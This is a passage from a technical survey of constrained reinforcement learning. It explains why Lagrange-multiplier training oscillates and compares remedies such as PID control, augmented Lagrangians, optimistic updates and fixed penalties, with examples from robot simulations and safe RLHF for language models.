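Without a KL penalty, the two-response policy jumps from always giving B to always giving A as $\lambda$ passes 1. Starting from 0.95 with $\eta=0.1$, the multiplier alternates between 0.95 and 1.05 forever, and the policy switches responses each time. A smaller step doesn't stop the switching, because no multiplier makes the 50% mixture the only optimal policy.

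Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives the general reason. Once the multiplier is fixed, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, which always has an optimal policy that never randomizes, but the best policy under a constraint may have to randomize. So even with the best multiplier, a developer could still train a policy that breaks the limit or wastes reward. Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move a third of the time, Alice wins equally often with any strategy, but unless she also picks each move a third of the time, Bob can change his strategy to exploit hers.

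*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patrolling robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a neutral zone between them. From either region it can stay or go to the neutral zone, and from the neutral zone it must go to one of the regions. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

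No choice of weights reliably leads to that policy. If the weights on both regions are below 1, the best policy spends half its time in the neutral zone, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If one region's weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the best policy never leaves that region. If both weights equal 1, all policies score the same.

In simulations, the policy kept switching between always leaving a region and always staying there. It spent exactly one third of its time in that region overall, though no single stretch had that share. When the policy learned by small gradient steps, delay made the swings larger. One multiplier passed the switching value of 1 at about update 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about update 390,000 because it first had to relearn the other behaviour. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime.

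Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep updating the multiplier after training ends. The policy takes the current multiplier as an extra input, so the robot continues to switch between behaviours as the multiplier rises and falls. They prove that the long-run averages then meet the requirements, with reward close to the best possible. This suits a patrol, where a long stay in one region can make up for a long absence. It would suit a chatbot badly, because everyone who asked a dangerous question during a harmful spell would get the harmful response, and a later harmless spell would not undo it.

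Researchers also disagree about whether the policy or the multiplier should change faster. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. Szepesvári argues that the multiplier should change faster, and shows why on a problem with two actions where the first must have a probability of at least one half. With a slow policy and a fast multiplier, its probability settled at one half, although slowly and with oscillations that Szepesvári found worrying. With the speeds reversed, the multiplier converged but the policy kept swinging between the extremes.

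The disagreement about slow multipliers arises mostly because policies tie for best in some problems and not in others. When each multiplier value has exactly one best policy, updating the multiplier slowly gives the policy time to reach it, but when the right policy is one of many that tie, slow updates only make the policy stay longer at each extreme.

### Averages and the last iterate

The two-response example without a KL penalty has a simple form when measured from its solution. Let $q=p-\tfrac12$ be the excess share of harmful responses and $\ell=\lambda-1$ the error in the multiplier. The Lagrangian becomes $2-2q\ell$. Apart from the constant, it is just a product of the two errors, which mathematicians call bilinear. If training updates both at once by gradient steps of size $\eta$, then

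$$q\leftarrow q-2\eta\,\ell,\qquad \ell\leftarrow \ell+2\eta\,q.$$

Squaring and adding shows that each update multiplies $q^2+\ell^2$ by $1+4\eta^2$. This factor is more than 1 however small the step, so the pair spirals outward from the solution.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives the general version. For a bilinear problem with coupling strength $\sigma$ (a singular value of its matrix, equal to 2 here) and step size $\eta$, the update has eigenvalues $1\pm i\eta\sigma$. The imaginary part makes the variables rotate, and they also move outward because each eigenvalue's magnitude, $\sqrt{1+\eta^2\sigma^2}$, is greater than 1. If $\eta\sigma=0.1$, a full turn takes about 63 updates and each turn is 37% wider than the last. A probability cannot go below 0 or above 1, so in practice the policy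 spends long periods at one extreme or the other.

The points on a loop surround the solution, so their average can be close to it while every point is far away. Most convergence theorems for these methods concern that average, and they need step sizes small enough to limit the spiraling. Lu and colleagues explain that the theorems cover a mixture policy, which is made by storing the policy from every update and then using one picked at random. Averaged over that random pick, both the reward and the constraints come within a small error $\epsilon$ of where they should be, but the policy picked may still violate the constraints badly.

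Developers normally deploy the last iterate, the policy at the final training step, because storing thousands of copies of a large network is impractical. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that averaging the networks' parameters does not average their policies. In the run that alternates between 14% and 86%, the mixture policy gives the harmful response half the time, which is exactly the limit. The last iterate gives it 14% or 86% of the time, depending on whether training stopped after an odd or even number of updates.

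Lu and colleagues compared a standard method with their own on a problem with two actions. The standard method's policy kept oscillating, while theirs converged to the best policy within the limit. Their method combines the entropy bonus with a small penalty on large multipliers, and it has a guarantee for a single final policy. The number of updates the guarantee requires grows like $1/\epsilon^5$, so halving the error takes about 32 times as many. If training starts from a policy already optimized for the first multiplier, the growth is $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ and the factor is about 11. The guarantee applies to a policy that the algorithm optimizes from the beginning after freezing the final multiplier, rather than to the policy from the last training step.

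### How much a KL penalty helps

The bilinear example of Li, Ju and Shroff has no KL penalty, whereas language-model training usually includes one. They argue that even with the penalty, the final policy lacks a guarantee because the Lagrangian remains linear in the multiplier. Their argument concerns what can be proved with standard theorems, so it does not show that training will oscillate.

A KL penalty removes the ties between policies. Latham and Moharrami show that each multiplier then has exactly one best policy, and that the constrained problem has exactly one solution. Uniqueness alone doesn't guarantee that training reaches that solution.

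The two-response example is small enough to check. Suppose that in each round the log-odds of the harmful response, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, move a fraction $\omega$ of the way to their best value for the current multiplier. (Yu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both analyse policy updates of this type.) Suppose also that the multiplier updates at the same moment, using the cost of the old policy. When the pair circles close to the solution, the size of the swings changes in each round by a factor of

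$$\sqrt{1-\omega\,(1-\eta/\beta)}.$$

The swings die out if $\eta<\beta$ and grow if $\eta>\beta$. With $\beta=0.04$ and $\omega=0.1$, a multiplier step of $\eta=0.02$ shrinks them by about 2.5% per round, and a step of 0.06 makes them grow by about as much. As $\beta$ approaches zero, so does the largest step that lets the swings die out, which agrees with the bilinear result.

The order of the updates also matters. If the policy moves first and the multiplier then uses the new policy's cost, the factor becomes $\sqrt{1-\omega}$, which is always below 1. The process then stays stable at $\omega=0.1$ for $\eta$ up to $38\beta$. Without any KL penalty, updates in this order circle the solution without spiralling inward or outward. The general training loop that Li, Ju and Shroff describe uses this order, but their example moves both variables at once, so it is less stable than the algorithms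 it is meant to illustrate.

The outward spiral therefore need not occur in language models trained with a KL penalty, but slow oscillation can. In the spring equation, the penalty adds damping $b=\beta/\mathrm{Var}(c)$, where $\mathrm{Var}(c)$ is the variance of the cost across responses. Damping is weak when the penalty is weak or when the policy's responses range from very safe to very harmful. These calculations also assume that the policy can set its log-odds directly, whereas a neural network shares its parameters across prompts. For neural networks, Li, Ju and Shroff prove only that their modified, optimistic method ends up near the solution, at a distance that depends on how well the network can represent the best policy.

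### Noisy and outdated costs

Training estimates the average cost from a sample of runs, whereas the analysis so far assumed an exact measurement. The robot that gets wedged against a hazard in one run out of ten has a true average cost of 20, within the limit of 25. If each update uses 20 runs, three wedged runs raise the measured average to 30. Three or more runs are wedged in about 32% of updates, and in those updates the multiplier rises even though the policy is within the limit.

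Noise keeps the policy moving even when the update is stable. In the two-response example with full re-optimization, suppose the measured cost has random error with standard deviation $s$. Near the solution, the policy's true cost then varies with a standard deviation of about

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{\eta/\beta}{2-\eta/\beta}}.$$

With 100 sampled responses per update, $s$ is 0.1, and the share of harmful responses varies by about 1 percentage point at $\eta=0.1\beta$, 5 points at $\eta=\beta$ and 9 points at $\eta=1.5\beta$. The variation grows with $\eta$ because larger steps average out less of the noise, and steps close to the stability limit of $2\beta$ amplify it.

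Outdated cost measurements lower the stability limit. If the cost comes from the policy one update ago, a similar calculation gives a limit of $\beta$ instead of $2\beta$. The limit falls to about $0.28\beta$ when costs are five updates old and about $0.15\beta$ when they are ten updates old. Averaging cost over many past episodes reduces noise but relies on older measurements, so it makes oscillation more likely unless the developer also reduces the step size.

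Yu and colleagues prove a related result for their own multiplier rule in problems with finitely many states. They multiply how much the policy changes per unit change in the multiplier by how much the multiplier changes per unit change in the policy. If the product $q$ is below 1, the policy and the multiplier settle close to a single point. The bound on the remaining error contains the critics' errors and the multiplier's errors, both divided by $1-q$, which doubles them at $q=0.5$ and multiplies them by ten at $q=0.9$.

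Cost critics add another delay. They learn from runs of earlier policies, so just after a robot has learned to avoid collisions, its critic may still predict them at the old rate. The multiplier is also high at that point, so training can push the robot further from the hazards than necessary. Some earlier methods used one critic for the combined score, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, so every change in $\lambda$ also made the critic's predictions wrong. Stooke and colleagues therefore trained separate critics for reward and cost. Changing $\lambda$ then changes only how training combines the two predictions, though the cost critic still has to catch up with the policy.

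### Multipliers that vary by state

Some designers want the limit to hold in every state, not just on average. That requires a separate multiplier for each state, and since a robot can be in infinitely many states, a neural network has to compute them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the oscillation worse, because the network spreads the usual delay and overshoot from one state to its neighbours. For example, a sharp rise in the multiplier at the edge of a hazard can also raise it on safe floor nearby, so the robot avoids places it could use.

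The network can also lose correct penalties. Once a robot has learned to avoid a dangerous corridor, it stops collecting data there. Training on other states can then lower the multiplier that the network outputs for the corridor, even though the corridor is as dangerous as before. If the corridor is a shortcut, the robot has a reason to return, and it incurs the same costs again before the multiplier recovers.

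With a single multiplier, an excess cost of 10 and a step size of 0.01 raise the multiplier by exactly 0.1. When a network outputs the multiplier for each state, the gradient step changes the network's parameters instead, so the change in the multiplier also depends on how sensitive the output is to those parameters at that state. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute the intended new multiplier for each state and train the network to match it, as in ordinary supervised learning.

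## Update rules that damp the oscillation

The basic multiplier update depends only on the accumulated violation, so the multiplier lags behind the cost. Most remedies either make the penalty respond to the current cost as well or correct each step using a prediction of the next one. One alternative replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

### PID control

Engineers have long dealt with this kind of lag through PID control, which responds to the present error (the proportional term), its accumulated total (integral) and its trend (derivative). Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier. After each round of training, their algorithm takes the measured average cost $J_C$ and the previous one, $J_C^{\text{prev}}$, and computes

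$$\Delta=J_C-d,\qquad I\leftarrow\max(0,\ I+\Delta),\qquad \partial=\max(0,\ J_C-J_C^{\text{prev}}),$$

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big).$$

The developer chooses the gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$. If $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, this is the basic update with step size $K_I$.

The $\max$ on $I$ keeps the integral from going negative during a long safe stretch and then holding the multiplier at zero through later violations. The $\max$ on $\partial$ lets the derivative term raise the multiplier when costs rise but not lower it when they fall.

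This example reuses the three invented rounds from earlier, with costs of 40, 31 and 19 and a limit of 25. The gains are $K_I=0.01$, $K_P=0.02$ and $K_D=0$, and the integral term starts at 0.30.

| Round | Measured cost | Integral term | Proportional term | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.45 | +0.30 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 31 | 0.51 | +0.12 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 19 | 0.45 | −0.12 | 0.33 |

The basic update uses only the integral term. Adding the proportional term makes the multiplier rise sharply in the first round and start falling in the second, while the cost is still over the limit.

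A large multiplier also makes the policy's gradient large, which can destabilize learning. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the objective by $1+\lambda$ and maximize

$$\frac{J_R-\lambda J_C}{1+\lambda}.$$

The weights on reward and cost then add up to 1. At $\lambda=1$ each is 0.5, and at $\lambda=9$ the reward weight is 0.1 and the cost weight is 0.9.

In the spring model of the oscillation, the proportional term acts as friction. Its contribution to the multiplier changes at the rate $K_P\,\dot x$, so the equation becomes

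$$\ddot x+(b+K_P)\,\dot x+\eta\,(x-d)=0.$$

With $b=0.2$ and $\eta=0.1$ as before, adding $K_P=0.5$ gives $(b+K_P)^2=0.49$, which exceeds the threshold of $4\eta=0.4$ and ends the oscillation. A cost that peaks at 40 now falls to about 28 in the time it previously took to fall to 19.7, and it approaches 25 without going below it. With many policy parameters, the proportional term adds a positive semidefinite matrix to the damping.

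The friction from a proportional term helps with delay, but it makes oscillation worse when the policy responds too steeply. For the chatbot with two possible responses and full re-optimization after each update, the basic rule was stable for steps below $2\beta$. By a similar calculation, adding a proportional term lowers the limit to $2(\beta-K_P)$, and no step size is stable once $K_P$ reaches $\beta$. The term passes every change in measured cost straight to the multiplier, and a steep policy responds with a larger change in cost in the opposite direction. The term also passes on sampling noise, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed the costs they fed to it.

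The derivative term acts more like added mass in the spring model. It slows the cost's rise towards the limit, but if it worked in both directions it could bring the oscillation back. In the example above, $K_D=0.5$ would raise the threshold for damping from 0.4 to 0.6, above 0.49. Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control may be prone to instability.

### Experiments with a four-legged robot

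In Safety Gym's tasks, a robot crosses an open arena to reach goals or press buttons, and hazards often lie in its path. The robots range from the simple Point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. Each episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the number in a task's name gives its difficulty.

Stooke and colleagues compared the basic update with PI control, which leaves out the derivative term, on DoggoButton1, where the robot presses buttons. The basic update produced oscillating costs with $K_I=0.01$. Adding $K_P=1$ damped the oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and the robot still earned good reward.

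They varied the integral gain widely on DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50. With the basic update, raising the gain had removed the oscillation but lowered reward. With $K_P=0.25$ or $K_P=1$, most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise at any integral gain above 0.0001. Reward stayed fairly high at gains below 0.1, so a developer has a wide range of workable settings.

To measure violations during training, they added up the excess cost over all updates:

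$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\ D(\pi_k)-d\big),$$

where $D(\pi_k)$ is the average undiscounted cost of the policy at update $k$. Safe rounds cannot cancel unsafe ones in this sum. A cost that alternates between 10 and 40 under a limit of 25 has an average exactly at the limit, but it adds 15 to the sum every second round.

On DoggoGoal2, PI control achieved combinations of high reward and low summed violation that the basic update did not reach at any gain. It also lowered the sum on PointGoal1, CarButton1 and DoggoButton1 for integral gains below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. (Each setting had only four runs, but the pattern was the same on all four tasks.)

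On DoggoButton1, a very fast multiplier lowered reward because the weight on cost, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, kept jumping between its extremes. When this weight is close to 1, the update contains almost none of the reward gradient, so the robot learns little about its task. PI control with an integral gain of 0.001 kept the weight fairly steady, so the robot could learn from reward at every update.

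The derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting the limit, with or without a proportional term. It also slowed the rise in cost while the policy was still within the limit, which gives anyone supervising a live system more time to intervene.

PID gains depend on the scale of the reward. If a developer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the multiplier and every gain must also be 10 times larger. Stooke and colleagues removed this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient. On PointGoal1, with $K_P=0.1$ and $K_I=0.001$, training then went almost identically when rewards were 10 times larger or 10 times smaller.

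### A quadratic term near the limit

The augmented Lagrangian puts the quick response into the policy's objective instead of the multiplier update. Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call their version APPO. It maximizes

$$J_R(\pi)-\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}+J_C(\pi)-d\Big)^2-\frac{\lambda^2}{\sigma^2}\right],$$

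where $\sigma$ is the strength of the quadratic term. Differentiating shows that the effective price of cost is $\max(0,\ \lambda+\sigma(J_C-d))$. With $\lambda=0.5$, $\sigma=0.1$ and a limit of 25, the price is zero up to a cost of 20, reaches 0.5 at the limit, and is 1.0 at a cost of 30. So the penalty begins before the policy violates the limit. After each policy update, the effective price becomes the new multiplier.

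In the spring model, the quadratic term adds $\sigma$ to the damping, just as the proportional term adds $K_P$. But the quadratic term changes the weight on the safety cost during the policy update, whereas PID control holds the multiplier fixed until the update ends.

This matters most when several policies tie. For the two-response chatbot without a KL penalty, no multiplier made the 50% mixture the unique best policy, but the quadratic term breaks the tie. With $\lambda=0.95$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the best policy gives the harmful response 75% of the time, at an average cost of 0.5. The multiplier then becomes $0.95+0.1\times0.5=1$, and the best policy at that value is the 50% mixture. This requires fully re-optimizing the policy and measuring its cost exactly, so the result would be less precise in real training.

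Dai and colleagues proved that a finite $\sigma$ is enough for the augmented problem to have the same solutions as the constrained one. Their algorithm raises $\sigma$ automatically when violations are too large. Among methods that stayed within the limit, APPO had the highest average return on six of eight simulated tasks. It tied with the basic update on the seventh. On the eighth, a humanoid running task, PID control had a higher return by 0.6, with returns of about 4,990.

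APPO's advantage in return varied by task. On Point Goal with a cost limit of 25, its return was 23.6, compared with 16.2 for the basic update and 11.3 for PID control, although another method reached 22.8. On Car Button the returns were 2.2, 1.8 and 1.0, but the 95% intervals for APPO and the basic update were more than 2 either way, so the ranking there means little. APPO's average cost on that task was 23.9, which is within the limit of 25, but the interval was plus or minus 52.3, so the true cost could be much higher.

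The clearest result came from a task where a simulated ant runs under cost limits of 60, 103 and 140. APPO's cost settled close to each limit, while the basic update's cost oscillated around it, so reducing the oscillation made the policy hug the boundary more exactly.

When a neural network supplies a separate multiplier for each state, adding the quadratic term in APPO's way is not enough, according to Zhang and colleagues. In their experiments it reduced the oscillation only somewhat and often lowered task performance. Their own method, ALaM, combines the quadratic term with the supervised training described earlier. For each state $s$, the network learns to output

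$$\max\big(0,\ \lambda(s)+\rho\,F(s)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the strength of the quadratic term and $F(s)$ measures future violations from that state, for example the total future cost. The constraint is $F(s)\le0$. If every unsafe step costs 1, the robot must never enter an unsafe state, which is much stricter than a limit on average cost.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions, and that any policy the training approaches in the limit is both feasible and optimal. They also report better safety, higher return and steadier training than earlier methods. But the target depends on $F$, so if a cost critic underestimates the danger in some state, the network learns too low a multiplier there.

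### Learning rates that depend on the multiplier

The best learning rate for the policy changes with the multiplier. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car at two fixed multipliers. A learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 at $\lambda=1$ but worse at $\lambda=5$.

They derive two formulas for the learning rate. The simpler one is

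$$\frac{1}{2(L_R+\lambda L_C)},$$

where $L_R$ and $L_C$ bound how quickly the reward and cost gradients can change. The other is proportional to the square of this expression. If $L_R=L_C$, the simpler formula is a constant divided by $1+\lambda$, and for plain gradient steps it has the same effect as Stooke and colleagues' rescaling.

The derivation assumes that the Lagrangian is strongly convex in the policy's parameters, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is generally false in reinforcement learning. In their experiments on four tasks with two base algorithms, the adaptive rates matched or beat constant ones, and training was more stable. The adaptive rates keep the policy's steps from becoming too large when the multiplier is high but do not by themselves remove the multiplier's lag.

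### Optimistic updates

A plain gradient step uses the current gradient $g_t$. An optimistic step uses

$$2g_t-g_{t-1}=g_t+(g_t-g_{t-1}),$$

which assumes that the gradient will change again by as much as it just did. If the cost has fallen from 40 to 31 and the limit is 25, the multiplier update uses an expected cost of 22 and lowers the multiplier, although the cost is still too high.

Leaving aside the clipping at zero, an optimistic update with step size $\eta$ changes the multiplier by $\eta(J_C-d)+\eta(J_C-J_C^{\text{prev}})$, which is the PI control update with $K_P=K_I=\eta$. Unlike PI control, this method also updates the policy with optimistic steps.

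In the bilinear example with $\eta\sigma=0.1$, where $\sigma$ is again the coupling strength, plain steps spiralled outward and each turn was 37% wider than the last. With optimistic steps for both the policy and the multiplier, each turn is about 27% narrower than the last. If only the multiplier is optimistic, the two keep circling at almost the same distance. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) prove in *ReLOAD* that for some problems, no combination of one optimistic and one ordinary player converges in the last iterate.

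ReLOAD is a reinforcement-learning method that uses optimistic updates for both the policy and the Lagrange multiplier. It keeps a copy of the previous value network to compare old and new predictions on the same samples. Its convergence proof applies when the algorithm optimizes directly over how often the policy visits each state and takes each action, which makes the problem convex. The proof does not cover neural-network policies.

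In a game called Catch, a paddle catches falling balls, but a constraint limits how long it may spend on the left side of the screen. With the standard method, the policy alternated between lingering on the left and ignoring every ball that fell there. ReLOAD's policy stayed on the right until the last moment, then made a single trip left to catch the ball.

Moskovitz and colleagues also assembled five robot-control tasks that make standard methods oscillate. In one, a two-legged walker must move forward while keeping its height under a limit. Standard training usually ended with the walker either lying down or walking normally and exceeding the limit, while ReLOAD produced a kneeling walk. Averaging over several runs hid the oscillation in standard training because the runs swung at different times.

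On all five tasks, ReLOAD ended with a higher score (reward minus a penalty for exceeding the limit) than the basic update, PID control or a fixed multiplier. The tasks were chosen because they cause oscillation, so the results show that ReLOAD can stop it but not how often developers will need ReLOAD.

### An optimistic method for language models

Li, Ju and Shroff give an optimistic method for language-model training with a guarantee for the last iterate. At each step it predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses the predictions to make the actual updates. When the method can set the probability of every response directly, they prove that

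$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t)\big]+\|\lambda^*-\lambda_t\|^2\ \le\ C\rho^{\,t-1},\qquad 0<\rho<1,$$

where $\pi^*$ and $\lambda^*$ are the best policy and multiplier and $C$ is a constant. The distance from the solution therefore shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step. The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, that all scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}>0$. It also requires suitably small steps.

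Neural networks share parameters across responses and learn from samples, so each update has some error. The bound for them has an extra term,

$$\frac{2(1-\rho^t)}{1-\rho}\;\text{gap}(\varepsilon,p_{\min}),$$

where $\varepsilon$ bounds the average error in an update. This term does not vanish with more training. If $\rho=0.99$, it grows to 200 times the gap. The gap also depends on $p_{\min}$, which is minute for long responses: a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has a probability of $10^{-100}$. So the theorem guarantees convergence to a neighbourhood of the solution, but the neighbourhood could be very large for a real language model.

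Their first experiment has two possible responses and allows one of them at most 30% of the time. With a multiplier step of 0.6 and $\beta=0.05$, the optimistic method converged and the standard one did not. By the stability calculation used earlier, the standard method would settle near the solution with a step below about 0.24. It would also settle with the original step if the policy were updated first and the multiplier update then used the new policy's cost.

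In the second experiment, Li, Ju and Shroff fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They chose step sizes large enough to make standard training unstable. The model trained with their method ended within the safety constraint with competitive reward, while the model trained with the standard method ended less safe. They present the results as charts without exact figures, and they scored the outputs with the same learned models that guided the training.

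The experiment does not test the algorithm in the theorem, because only the multiplier update was optimistic and the policy used a standard training method. By the equivalence above, the multiplier update is PI control with equal gains, applied to the logarithm of the multiplier. The result suggests that PI control can rescue badly tuned language-model training, but we don't know whether it would beat a well-tuned basic update.

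### A fixed penalty above the limit

A developer can also avoid the oscillating multiplier by not changing it at all. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit and colleagues maximize

$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

with a fixed weight $\lambda$, plus the usual KL penalty. They call the method CS-RLHF. Unlike the ordinary Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier, this objective gives no credit for being safer than the limit.

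The robot example shows why this can work. At a weight of 0.5, the reckless policy scores $30-0.5\times15=22.5$, the careful policy scores 22, and the best mixture within the limit scores highest, at 24. The same mixture scores highest at any weight above 0.4, the price of cost at the limit, because the penalty for exceeding the limit is then larger than the reward gained. At a weight of 0.3, the reckless policy scores highest, at 25.5. The developer can therefore use any weight safely above the price without knowing the price exactly.

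Pandit and colleagues prove a guarantee that does not require knowing the price. If rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ and the weight is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy exceeds the cost limit by at most $\epsilon$. The proof in effect assumes nonnegative rewards; if they can go down to $-R_{\max}$, doubling the weight restores the guarantee. The guarantee can require a far larger weight than necessary. For the robot, with a maximum reward of 30 and an allowed excess of 1, it requires a weight of 30, which is 75 times the price. It also covers only the average cost, and only for a policy that fully optimizes the objective.

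A very large weight makes that optimization harder. The penalty's gradient is zero just below the limit and jumps to full strength just above it. With finite steps, the policy's cost rises until it crosses the limit, and then the penalty pushes the policy back in proportion to the weight. So a fixed weight removes the lag, but the policy can still oscillate across the limit, especially when cost measurements are noisy.

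People compared responses from CS-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training). They judged CS-RLHF's response less harmful in 677 cases and more harmful in 455, with 40 ties. They judged it more helpful in 602 cases and less helpful in 503. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, 106 of CS-RLHF's responses were classified as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's, but the classifications came from CS-RLHF's own cost model.

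The weight proved hard to choose. With weights between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. A weight of 30 brought every response into the safe region but made many of them much less helpful. This conflicts with the theory, which predicts that any two weights above the optimal Lagrange multiplier should lead to the same best policy. Perhaps the lower weights were below that multiplier, or training with the higher one overshot and never recovered the lost helpfulness. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the right weight depends on the task.

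The right penalty size can also depend on the limit, because the Lagrange multiplier is the slope of the reward–cost frontier at that limit. Dai and colleagues tuned several methods on Point Goal at a limit of 50, then lowered it to 25 without retuning. APPO adapted, but they concluded that P3O, which also uses a fixed penalty above the limit, may need new settings.

### A comparison without a consistent winner

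New methods usually do well in the papers that introduce them, but Spoor and colleagues were not proposing a new rule. They used 2,000 of their 2,480 training runs to trace the reward–cost frontiers described earlier. They used the other 480 to compare the basic multiplier update, PID control, and a fixed multiplier read from the frontier, at two cost limits on each of eight tasks.

Here is how often each had the highest return among those whose average cost met the limit, and how often its average cost exceeded the limit.

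| Method | Best within the limit | Average cost over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Basic update | 7 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| PID control | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Fixed multiplier | 2 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In the remaining setting, PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. No method consistently performed best, and the best one often changed with the limit on the same task. On the Circle task, for example, the fixed multiplier performed best at a limit of 10 and PID control at 25.

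PID control failed most severely on PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 10, where it ended at an average cost of 27.5, compared with 9.1 for the basic update. Its return was also much higher, at 22.3 against 6.6, as one would expect from a policy that the limit barely constrains.

The gains probably explain part of this. Spoor and colleagues used $K_P=K_I=0.0001$ and $K_D=0$, whereas the basic update had a step size of 0.035, 350 times the integral gain. At an excess cost of 17.5, the PID multiplier takes about 570 updates to rise by 1, roughly a third of the run, while the basic update, as they write it, takes two. On Safety Gym's version of the task, Stooke and colleagues had used an integral gain 10 times larger and a proportional gain 1,000 times larger. Spoor and colleagues list their use of a single PID setting as a limitation.

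The comparison is therefore weak evidence against PID control, but good evidence that a developer cannot expect default gains to work. It also provides little evidence about oscillation, because it includes only averaged costs.

### Damping does not correct the cost estimate

These methods all make the policy settle where its estimated cost meets the limit, but none of them corrects errors in the estimate. If the estimate is too low, a well-damped run stays over the limit, whereas an oscillating one would at least pass through safer policies now and then.

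In the robot experiments, a cost critic's errors can distort the policy, but the multiplier responds to the cost that the simulator counts. A chatbot has no simulator to count the cost, so its cost model's errors affect the multiplier as well as the policy.

Pandit and colleagues tested the effects of the cost model and the training objective separately. They trained four language models, one for each combination of cost model (Safe RLHF's or their own) and objective, and asked people to judge the responses.

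| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Changing multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Changing multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing only the objective raised the share of safe responses by 6.3 percentage points, while changing only the cost model raised it by 11.3. The fixed penalty helped much more with the new cost model, adding 18.3 points. The prompts came from Pandit and colleagues' dataset, which resembles the data behind their cost model, so the gain from that model may be smaller on other prompts.

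## Underestimated long-run cost and pessimistic ensembles

In simulated robot tasks, cost critics tend to underestimate future cost. Training steers the policy towards actions with low estimated cost. Some of those actions are safe, but others have low estimates only because of errors in the critic.

### Choosing the lowest estimate

Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions, each with a true future cost of 10. The critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. If the robot picks the action with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 6.9, because the lowest of ten such errors averages about 1.54 standard deviations below zero. The true cost of the chosen action is still 10. With 100 actions, the lowest estimate would average about 5.

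This selection effect occurs for any errors $\epsilon_a$ that average zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a\,(Q_C(s,a)+\epsilon_a)\big]\le\min_a Q_C(s,a).$$

The effect is smaller when the true costs differ widely, because the action with the lowest estimate is then usually the one with the lowest true cost. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot picks the action with the highest estimate, so the same effect makes reward critics' estimates too high.

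The effect is weaker for a constrained policy, which is optimized for reward as well as low cost. Suppose the estimated rewards of the ten actions also vary with a standard deviation of 2, and the robot maximizes estimated reward minus $\lambda$ times estimated cost. The critic then underestimates the chosen action's cost by about 1.4 on average at $\lambda=0.5$ and by about 2.8 at $\lambda=2$. At $\lambda=0$ there is no bias, because the robot ignores cost. The bias is therefore largest when the multiplier is high, which is usually when the policy has been breaking the limit.

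Most robot policies are neural networks that move gradually towards actions with better estimates, rather than picking from a list. Gao and colleagues adapt a result about reward critics to show that small policy steps lead to the same bias. They assume that the critic does not overestimate the cost of the policy that a perfect critic would have produced.

### How the error spreads

The critic's training target includes its own prediction for the next step. If that prediction is 3.1 too low, the target is also about 3.1 too low, and the error spreads to earlier states, where new errors can add to it. If selection lowered the prediction by 0.1 at every step, then with $\gamma=0.99$ the total bias would grow to $0.1\times0.99/0.01=9.9$. This is an extreme case, because real errors vary from state to state and partly cancel.

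The error can also affect the multiplier. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, the multiplier responded to costs that the simulator counted in fresh runs. Off-policy methods instead learn repeatedly from stored steps, including those that earlier policies took. This saves a lot of running time, but old runs do not show the current policy's cost, so the multiplier may have to rely on the critic too.

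Suppose the limit is 25, the true cost is 27 and the critic's estimate is 24. With a step size of 0.01, the multiplier should rise by 0.02, but it falls by 0.01. If the true cost were 40 and the estimate 37, the same error would hardly matter, because the multiplier would still rise by 0.12 instead of 0.15. An error of 3 reverses the update only near the limit, but boundary-hugging keeps the policy there for much of training.

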